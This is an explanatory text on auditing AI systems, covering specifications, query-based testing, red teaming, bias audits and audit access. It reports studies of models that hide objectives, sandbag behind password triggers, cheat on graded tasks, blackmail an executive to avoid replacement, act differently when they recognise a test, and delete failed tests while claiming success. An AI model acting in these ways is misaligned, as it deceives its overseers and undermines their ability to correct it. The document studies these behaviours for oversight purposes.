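Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how, it gave the school method of carrying the one. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of how it works.

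*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real audit. The researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment supports giving auditors deeper access, but does not show how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

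In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and compared the tools it could use. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied queries.

Interpretability is most convincing when it leads to a finding that an auditor can confirm. If researchers find an internal signal that seems to represent flattery, weaken it and see the model flatter less, they have good evidence that the signal is a cause of the flattery. Failing to find such a signal is only weak evidence that none exists, because much of a model's computation remains unexplained.

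### Specifications for narrow and general systems

For a narrow system, a specification is a list of requirements. Software that reads X-rays in an emergency department might have to flag at least 95% of patients with fractures for urgent review, flag no more than 10% of all patients, and leave children to a radiologist. An auditor can write a test for each requirement, and can also find conflicts between requirements before testing anything. If 12% of patients have a fracture, flagging 95% of them means sending at least 0.95 × 12% = 11.4% of all patients for urgent review, so no software could meet the first two requirements.

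A general model has too many uses to list, so its developer may instead publish a statement of intended and forbidden uses, or a longer document about how the model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec contains many specific rules and an order of authority for resolving conflicting instructions. Anthropic's constitution, which *Model Integrity and Character* puts at 84 pages, mostly describes the character and judgement Anthropic wants Claude models to have. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, written from an OpenAI perspective, compares it to a letter from Anthropic to Claude.

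An auditor can ask whether such a document is internally consistent, whether the model follows it, and whether the behaviour it prescribes is right. The answers are largely independent, since a model can follow a bad rule.

### Is the specification consistent with itself?

Nobody can compare every pair of principles in every situation by hand. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts between principles by studying where models disagree. They reasoned that models trained on a clear specification should give similar answers, and that their answers will diverge more where the specification is vague or contradictory.

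The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected about 300,000 varied ones. In one, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

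Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. An AI judge scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. It counted as high at 1.5 or above; six scores of 6 and six of a neutral 3, for example, give 1.5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

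Zhang and colleagues then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using a majority vote of three AI judges. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, the judges found a problem with all five answers 1.1% of the time. In 1,000 scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed, the figure was 5.1%, rising from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

Some of these cases revealed conflicts in the text. One principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others require it to avoid helping with harm, so when a request could serve either research or an attack, the judges could fault a model for answering and also for refusing. Other scenarios showed that some rules were too coarse. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a gun. The judges found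 every answer compliant, even though only some suggested safer forms of protection.

The judges often disagreed with one another. They flagged 48%, 36% and 37% of 5,000 answers, and any two of them agreed about 72% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each judge flagged 40% of answers at random, two judges would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

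κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.42 indicates moderate agreement. In one disputed case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving out established science was misleading. People could disagree in the same way, which suggests that the wording is part of the problem.

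High disagreement is a good way to choose scenarios for a person to read, but it does not prove that the specification contradicts itself. Five models from the same company may also share a fault from their training. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec said that no topic was off limits. Zhang and colleagues see this as a tension between factual accuracy and presenting all views. An auditor might reasonably call it a plain failure to follow the rule on presenting views.

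### Does the system follow its specification?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a minimum standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when another copy of that model is the judge. The paper calls this three-way consistency because it compares the specification, the model's answers and the model's judgements. Using the developer's own model as the judge makes it hard for the developer to blame a poor result on a hostile judge.

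The researchers split three published documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, keeping 20 for each statement. They used these 2,360 prompts to test 16 models from six developers. When tested against its own developer's document, Anthropic's model complied on 82% of the prompts, OpenAI's on 76% and Google's on 64%. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results, so these rates apparently don't just reflect models' bias toward their own answers.

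The researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so these figures do not mean that the models broke the rules in a fifth to a third of ordinary conversations. The ranking is also unreliable because some documents are harder to follow than others. Google's was a 2022 list of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research system, so a low score for Gemini is weak evidence of whether Google keeps its current promises.

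Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, address unequal difficulty by testing unrelated models on the same documents. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and several financial regulations. Three AI models selected the obligations that a system could keep or break in a single response. After further exclusions, 397 remained, and the researchers wrote four prompts for each, ranging from a direct request to one that pressured the model to break the rule.

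Rhodes and Singer tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on rules in the Model Spec that use words such as "must". It violated them on 58 of 160 prompts, or 36%. On the corresponding rules in Anthropic's constitution, Claude Haiku had no violations on 88 prompts and Claude Sonnet had 3 on 87. But the two Claude models also violated the Model Spec's rules on about 19% of prompts, and models from Google and Meta, which had no connection with either document, also did better on the constitution. Much of the apparent gap between the companies therefore came from differences between the documents. After allowing for this, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models comply better with their own developer's specification.

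The failure rate also depends on how the researchers count failures. If one violation in four prompts is enough to count a rule as broken, GPT-4o broke 71% of the strict rules instead of 36%. Both figures are correct, so auditors have to state how they counted.

GPT-4o was also sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec used in the test, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. The researchers therefore tested GPT-5.5, which came out four months after the document, on half of the prompts. It violated the spec on 32% of the prompts drawn from strict rules, less often than GPT-4o (42%) but more often than the two Claude models (22% to 23%), even though the spec is OpenAI's own.

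The main results used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, which could have favoured Claude. On a smaller set of stored answers, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35% with that judge, 23% with a judge from Google and 43% with one from OpenAI, but the order of the models hardly changed. Auditors can therefore trust a ranking from such a test more than any single percentage, and should report results from several judges.

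The percentages may also be too high, because the extraction step sometimes dropped a rule's qualifications. "Never do X unless the user is in danger" might become "never do X", and a model that made the proper exception would fail. Only one expert checked the selection of obligations, using 60 examples.

### Is it the right specification?

One rule in the Model Spec told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have saved the person's life. The fault was in the rule's wording, so an auditor who reported only the low score would have misled the developer. Training the model to score better on this rule might have made it less useful in an emergency.

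Judging whether a specification is right requires an outside standard, such as a law, professional guidance or the views of the people affected. Laws often do not specify how a model should answer. Rhodes and Singer judged that 68% of the obligations in the two companies' documents could apply to a single AI response, but only 25% of those in financial conduct regulations. The EU AI Act, for instance, makes providers responsible for designing systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, but somebody still has to decide what the chatbot should say.

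Sources also disagree about how detailed a specification should be. The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's earlier constitution for letting the model decide how to balance competing principles, which left the intended behaviour unclear. *Model Integrity and Character* defends relying on character because an AI system will meet situations that no rulebook anticipated. Detailed rules are easier to audit but can fail in cases like the CPR one. A specification that relies on the model's judgement can cover new situations, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether the model followed it.

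Auditors cannot settle every such dispute. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive, so a developer has to choose between them. An auditor can check that the developer chose openly, recorded its reasons and consulted people the choice would affect.

### Model properties and application properties

A model property belongs to the trained network and carries over, at least partly, into the products built on it, while an application property depends on the whole product and its setting. Mökander and colleagues recommend that model audits focus on measurable characteristics that matter socially and predictably affect later applications. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract training data.

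An application can be more or less reliable than tests of its underlying model would suggest. Mökander and colleagues warn that a model can do well on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test with 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and still be unreliable in a specialised field. Conversely, a model that can't reliably recall train times may work perfectly in an application that looks up every departure in a current timetable.

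#### Functionality audits

A functionality audit examines an application's purpose. The auditor first asks whether that purpose is lawful and ethical. If it is not, the quality of the model is irrelevant. The auditor then asks whether the purpose fits the model's intended uses and stated limits.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that recommends drug doses for children, but according to the model's documentation, the developer tested the model only on questions about adults. The purpose may be lawful, but the documented tests don't support it. The auditor would ask for separate tests on children's doses and compare the company's advertising with the results. This kind of audit depends on honest documentation from the model's developer.

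#### Impact audits

An impact audit examines how a system affects users, other people and the environment, regardless of what the company intended. Before release, auditors can run controlled trials or work through plausible scenarios. After release, they can review outputs, interview users and track complaints.

Cause and effect are hard to establish. If patients who use a symptom checker visit their doctors less often, the checker may be reassuring healthy people or misleading sick ones. To find out, the auditor would need to know what happened to those patients later, and ideally compare them with similar people who did not use the product. The auditor could not learn this by querying the checker.

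#### Why discrimination depends on the application

Discrimination is mainly a matter for application audits because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the law. Considering a patient's sex may improve a diagnosis, but considering a job applicant's sex is usually unlawful.

Even within hiring, two employers can get different results from the same model. Suppose a model scores 100 male and 100 female applicants. Sixty men and 54 women score at least 60 points, but only 20 men and 12 women score at least 80. An employer that interviews everyone with at least 60 points selects women at 54/60 = 90% of the rate for men. With a threshold of 80, the ratio falls to 12/20 = 60%. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so only the first employer would pass. An auditor of the model could report the two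 score distributions but would not know which threshold an employer will choose, or whether a manager will overrule it.

### The test of seven chatbots on voting questions

A dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026 shows why an audit must state whether it tested a model or a product. In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers from October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

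Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Software companies use this interface to build their own products, while most of the public uses Claude's website or app. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained similar results on the web interface.

The objection is reasonable in principle. Researchers who ran a similar test in 2024 acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) that developer interfaces sometimes give different answers from the public chatbots. Some voting information is available only in the product. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT connects directly to Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with state and local officials. A test that reached OpenAI's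 model outside ChatGPT could miss this connection. Ahmed and colleagues also cite research showing that providers may serve compressed versions of a model through developer interfaces without disclosing it.

But the nonprofit's reply matters to this objection, because if Claude made about as many mistakes on the website, the missing safeguards cannot explain most of the errors. Anthropic said only that some safeguards "may" have been inactive, and it should be able to tell from its own records which ones were.

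An auditor could find out whether the website's safeguards reduce errors by putting the same questions to Claude through the developer interface and the website on the same day, and recording the model version, the system prompt and whether web search was on. If the error rates were 33% through the developer interface and 10% on the website, the safeguards would be working, and companies that build voting tools without them would risk the higher rate. If both rates were about 33%, people using the website would get wrong answers about as often as those using the developer interface. To compare Claude with the other chatbots, the testers would also have to reach all of them by equivalent routes.

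The product can also change between tests. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October result may no longer hold. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the study, so error rates from before and after that date would describe different products.

A researcher at States United said that "factual accuracy isn’t the only measure that matters", because chatbots also gave incomplete answers and often relied on crowdsourced websites instead of official ones. An answer can give the right deadline but leave out the identity document a voter needs. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that voting rules differ between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. Its researchers used 2,400 prompts covering ten states,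 400 for each of six models, which gives far more local detail than a general test of truthfulness.

An impact auditor would also need to know how many people ask these questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai (5,100 in every million) were about elections or voting. Multiplying this by the one-in-three error rate would give an unreliable estimate of 1,700 wrong answers, because many of those conversations are about candidates or polls, and the testers' questions may be harder than the ones voters ask. The auditor would also have to ask voters whether they checked the answers elsewhere or went to the wrong polling place because of them.

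## Auditing by querying the system

The travel company's £200 refund limit is only in its assistant's system prompt, so an auditor has to send the assistant requests and see whether it keeps to the limit. Outside evaluators rely heavily on querying, partly because it needs little access.

### The procedure

The auditor first chooses a property to test, here that the assistant never refunds more than £200 on one booking. The auditor then defines what counts as a failure before seeing any results. For instance, the assistant might promise a customer £300 and pay nothing, or pay £150 twice for the same booking. An auditor who decides afterwards whether these are failures can make the result look better or worse.

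The choice of inputs determines what the result applies to. If the auditor draws 400 of last month's refund requests at random, the result applies to ordinary customers. The auditor can also write requests in which customers lie or plead, but should report those results separately.

When running the inputs, the auditor records the date, the model version, the system prompt and the tools that were switched on. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the assistant may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Many auditors therefore run each input several times. Repeats tell them less than new inputs would, however. With 400 requests run five times each, the auditor has 2,000 results, but they are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

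n = 2,000 / (1 + 4ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same request. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 results give about as much information as 667 independent ones. If the assistant always does the same thing with the same request, ρ is 1 and they give as much information as 400.

Grading is easy when the auditor can check a record, such as the payment log for refunds. To judge medical advice, the auditor needs an expert or another AI model. Automatic checks can also pass work that they should fail. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks that required finding a hidden string of characters. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average. But 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating.

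Finally, the auditor estimates how often the assistant exceeds the limit. If it did so in 24 of the 400 requests, the estimate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 9%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for badly chosen inputs or grading mistakes.

### Benchmarks and paired inputs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Because every model gets the same tasks, auditors can compare models and repeat the test on later versions. But the tasks may have little to do with a particular product, and developers can train their models for a test they know.

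Paired inputs are better for testing whether one attribute affects the outcome. The method comes from field experiments on hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), they reported that CVs with names common among white Americans received about 50% more calls from employers than those with names common among Black Americans. An auditor can give software the same CV twice and change only the name, which an employer would notice.

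Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 CVs. The hiring tool accepts both versions of 700 and rejects both versions of 200. In 70 pairs it accepts only the version with the white name, and in 30 pairs only the other version. The acceptance rates are 77% and 73%, a difference of 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. If the auditor had used two separate groups of 1,000 CVs and found the same rates, the margin would have been about 3.8 points, because the groups would also have differed in ways unrelated to the names.

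The experiment shows only the effect of the name. A tool that ignores names may still mark applicants down for a postcode or college closely associated with race. The auditor would have to vary those too, or look at outcomes for real applicants.

### Adversarial testing by people and by models

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make a system fail. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. A similar competition in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

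A low success rate per attempt can sound more reassuring than it should. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.997^1000) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and reuse what works. Auditors can also infer little from the rate about ordinary users, who are not trying to break the system.

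Paying people to query a system is expensive, so auditors increasingly use AI models to write the queries, hold the conversations and grade the answers. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that Anthropic developed to hold hundreds of probing conversations at once. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into test models.

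The findings of such a tool depend heavily on where it is told to look. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the AI investigator in *AuditBench* the results of Petri, a program that expands short instructions into long test conversations. With Petri's results, the investigator detected a hidden tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat alone. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard instructions concentrate on matters such as sabotage, and the investigator tended to follow Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself.

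### Clean results at large scale

Suppose a chatbot handles ten million requests a day, and an auditor finds no failures in 3,000 requests drawn at random. By the bound for clean samples, roughly 3/n, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 failures a day. The auditor would need 300,000 clean answers to lower the bound to 100 failures a day, and 30 million to lower it to one.

Whether 10,000 failures matter depends on what they are. A wrong opening time is a nuisance, but instructions for making a poison could be disastrous even once. To find rare and severe failures, auditors do better to concentrate on the requests most likely to cause them, though they then can't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

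#### When the test inputs differ from real use

The bound weakens quickly when the test leaves out some kinds of requests that users make. Suppose all 3,000 questions were in English, while 5% of real requests are in other languages. The clean result limits failures among the 9.5 million English requests to about 9,500 a day, but sets no limit on failures among the other 500,000 requests.

Querying a system can also miss behaviour that appears mainly in situations the auditor did not test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, among AI agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat themselves. In networks of 256 agents,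 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An auditor who accurately measured how often each agent cheated alone could therefore still badly underestimate how often the same agents would cheat in a team.

#### When the grader makes mistakes

Graders miss failures and also raise false alarms. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches, f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, and p the true failure rate. The grader then flags this share of all answers:

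flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 80%, f = 2% and p = 1%, the grader flags 2.78% of the answers, nearly three times the true failure rate, and most of the flags are false alarms. An auditor who knows s and f can work backwards:

p = (flagged − f) / (s − f) = (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 1%

To learn s and f, the auditor needs cases with known answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* checked its automated monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, but still treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This works only for the planted loopholes, and an agent may find others.

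Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and that in less than half of cases they described their actions as wrong.

### An outcome test under New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

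The auditor usually works from records of how the tool treated real applicants, and may use test data if there are too few records. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of the women and 50% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

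A ratio of 0.6 is well below the four-fifths rule of thumb, but the auditor has to consider the sample size. With 100 women and 100 men, the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.86, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. With 1,000 of each, the interval narrows to between 0.54 and 0.67.

The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, because separate ratios for each can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white men, 40% of Black men, 40% of white women and 60% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women then both have a selection rate of 50%, as do Black and white applicants. The ratios for sex and for race are both 1.0, but the ratio for Black men and for white women is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

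The impact ratio does not show why the rates differ. The tool may be treating equally qualified applicants differently, or one group may have had more of the relevant experience. Paired inputs could help distinguish these explanations. The ratio also does not show whether the tool chooses good employees, since a tool that selected people at random would have a ratio near 1.0. The law covers race and sex but not, for example, age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.6, though discrimination law still applies to the employer.

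#### Compliance and enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents when the law was still new. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Employers have much discretion in deciding whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no tool that it covers. The title refers to this ambiguity.

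That was the position in 2024. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies where the department had found one.

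These findings show that the department's own low count was unreliable. They cover only potential violations at a small number of companies, which is too little to establish that half of the city's employers break the law. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate, and that it agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Even a technically sound outcome test is of little use to applicants if employers can skip it and nobody checks.

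### What deeper access adds

By January 2024, auditors of the leading AI systems had mostly been limited to querying them. That month, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with access to a model's weights could attack it more effectively, study its internal calculations and train it further to see what it could do. They also argued that auditors could design better-targeted tests if they had documents and data from the developer.

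Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* described the strengths of querying. An auditor can test how a system handles situations that have not yet arisen, and can use the same method whatever the system's internal design. Both papers relied mainly on argument and on examples from earlier research. Neither could cite an experiment in which auditors with different access had examined the same model for the same hidden fault.

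In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a contest to find a model's hidden fault, and only the team without the weights and training data failed. To create the fault, they trained the model on documents describing supposed errors in the scoring software, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. One supposed error was that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. The model also began to exploit errors described in the documents that it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the software. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

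The teams knew only that something might be wrong with the model. The successful teams studied its internals, attacked it with unusual prompts and searched the training data. Only one team was limited to queries, and it failed, but it is unclear how much of the difference in results was due to skill or luck.

In newer tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI investigator that could only chat with the target model identified its hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as raw text. Tools for reading the model's internals did worse than the best tool on average, but they sometimes made a large difference. Out of 16 attempts with each method, the investigator detected a hidden bias against AI regulation once with chat alone, eight times with one of these tools, and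 15 times with a tool that sent the model many prompts with the start of the answer already written.

This result is only partly good news for outside auditors. Most chatbots do not let the public write the start of the model's answer or feed it raw text, so an auditor would need the developer's cooperation to use the best tools. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use the evidence it had. It could make ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct.

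How the researchers had hidden the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested a form of concealment that is harder to detect: sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, for instance to appear less dangerous in an evaluation. One group at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second group had to work out which models were sandbagging.

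The second group spent 160 person-hours querying the models and studying their internals, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones, which had been given odd habits, such as using double negatives, as a distraction. After another 80 hours, in which the group could also train the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would typically get two or three right.

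Training was still the most useful method. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. But honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor can therefore get a better estimate of a model's capability by training it, without settling whether it was sandbagging.

Auditors have done better with models that were not trained to conceal their behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three such models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

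Together, the experiments support Casper and colleagues' claim that queries alone are not enough when a model may be hiding something. They give less support to the idea that access to the weights solves the problem. The training data helped in 2025, and further training helped against sandbagging, but researchers had deliberately planted the faults in all of these models. Faults that arise by accident could be easier or harder to find.

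### What a comparison of cheating agents shows

In December 2026 Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. The testers ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

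| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In these scenarios, some models cheat far more than others. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly due to chance. A developer's name is also a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's two models in the table have very different rates.

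Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can hide very different patterns. A model would score 4% if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company that wants to use an agent for one kind of work should look at the results for that work, which Gray Swan publishes.

The comparison does not explain what causes the differences. In AISI's tests on hacking tasks, attempts to cheat did not become more or less common as models became more capable, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An auditor would need the developers'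 records to find out what in the training made the difference.

These rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. The rates also depend on the prompt's wording. When Kouremetis added a strict warning with a list of forbidden behaviour, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A ranking of models might therefore change with the instructions.

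It would also change if another property were tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, which the same tracker tests separately. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Readers can check its published data but not the test items, which it keeps secret.

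### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural test is informative only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently because their software detected emissions tests, and a language model may similarly recognise a test from an artificial prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives this as a reason why behaviour alone cannot show whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended. A system with other aims might act as its testers hope in order to pass.

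Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said the situation was a test. The difference is large, but it is only a correlation because the researchers did not control what the model believed.

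Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that models it was testing had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet. Its researchers were unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). An agent that believes a scenario is fictional may do things it would avoid in ordinary work.

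Auditors can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use. They can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. However, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they may also recognise tests without mentioning it. Researchers with access to the weights have tried to suppress the internal signals associated with tests, but doing so may also affect other behaviour.

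Auditors can also examine real use instead of running tests. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success each occurred in about 2% of them. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Examining real sessions avoids the problem of artificial prompts, but any harm found has already happened, and users must agree to share their sessions.

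### Test material in the training data

A model may do well on a test because the questions and answers were in its training data, in which case the score measures memorization. This happens easily by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, where people post benchmarks.

An auditor can check whether a model was trained on a test's questions by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing its scores. Researchers at Scale AI did this for a well-known set of school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. The new questions must be no harder than the old ones, because harder questions would lower scores even if the model had never seen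 the originals. Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, is a less dependable way to check.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for others to judge whether the questions are fair. The protection is also not permanent, because a developer receives a copy of the questions when its model answers them through its own service. An auditor can ask the developer to agree not to keep the queries or train on them, and can replace some of the questions each time it runs the test.

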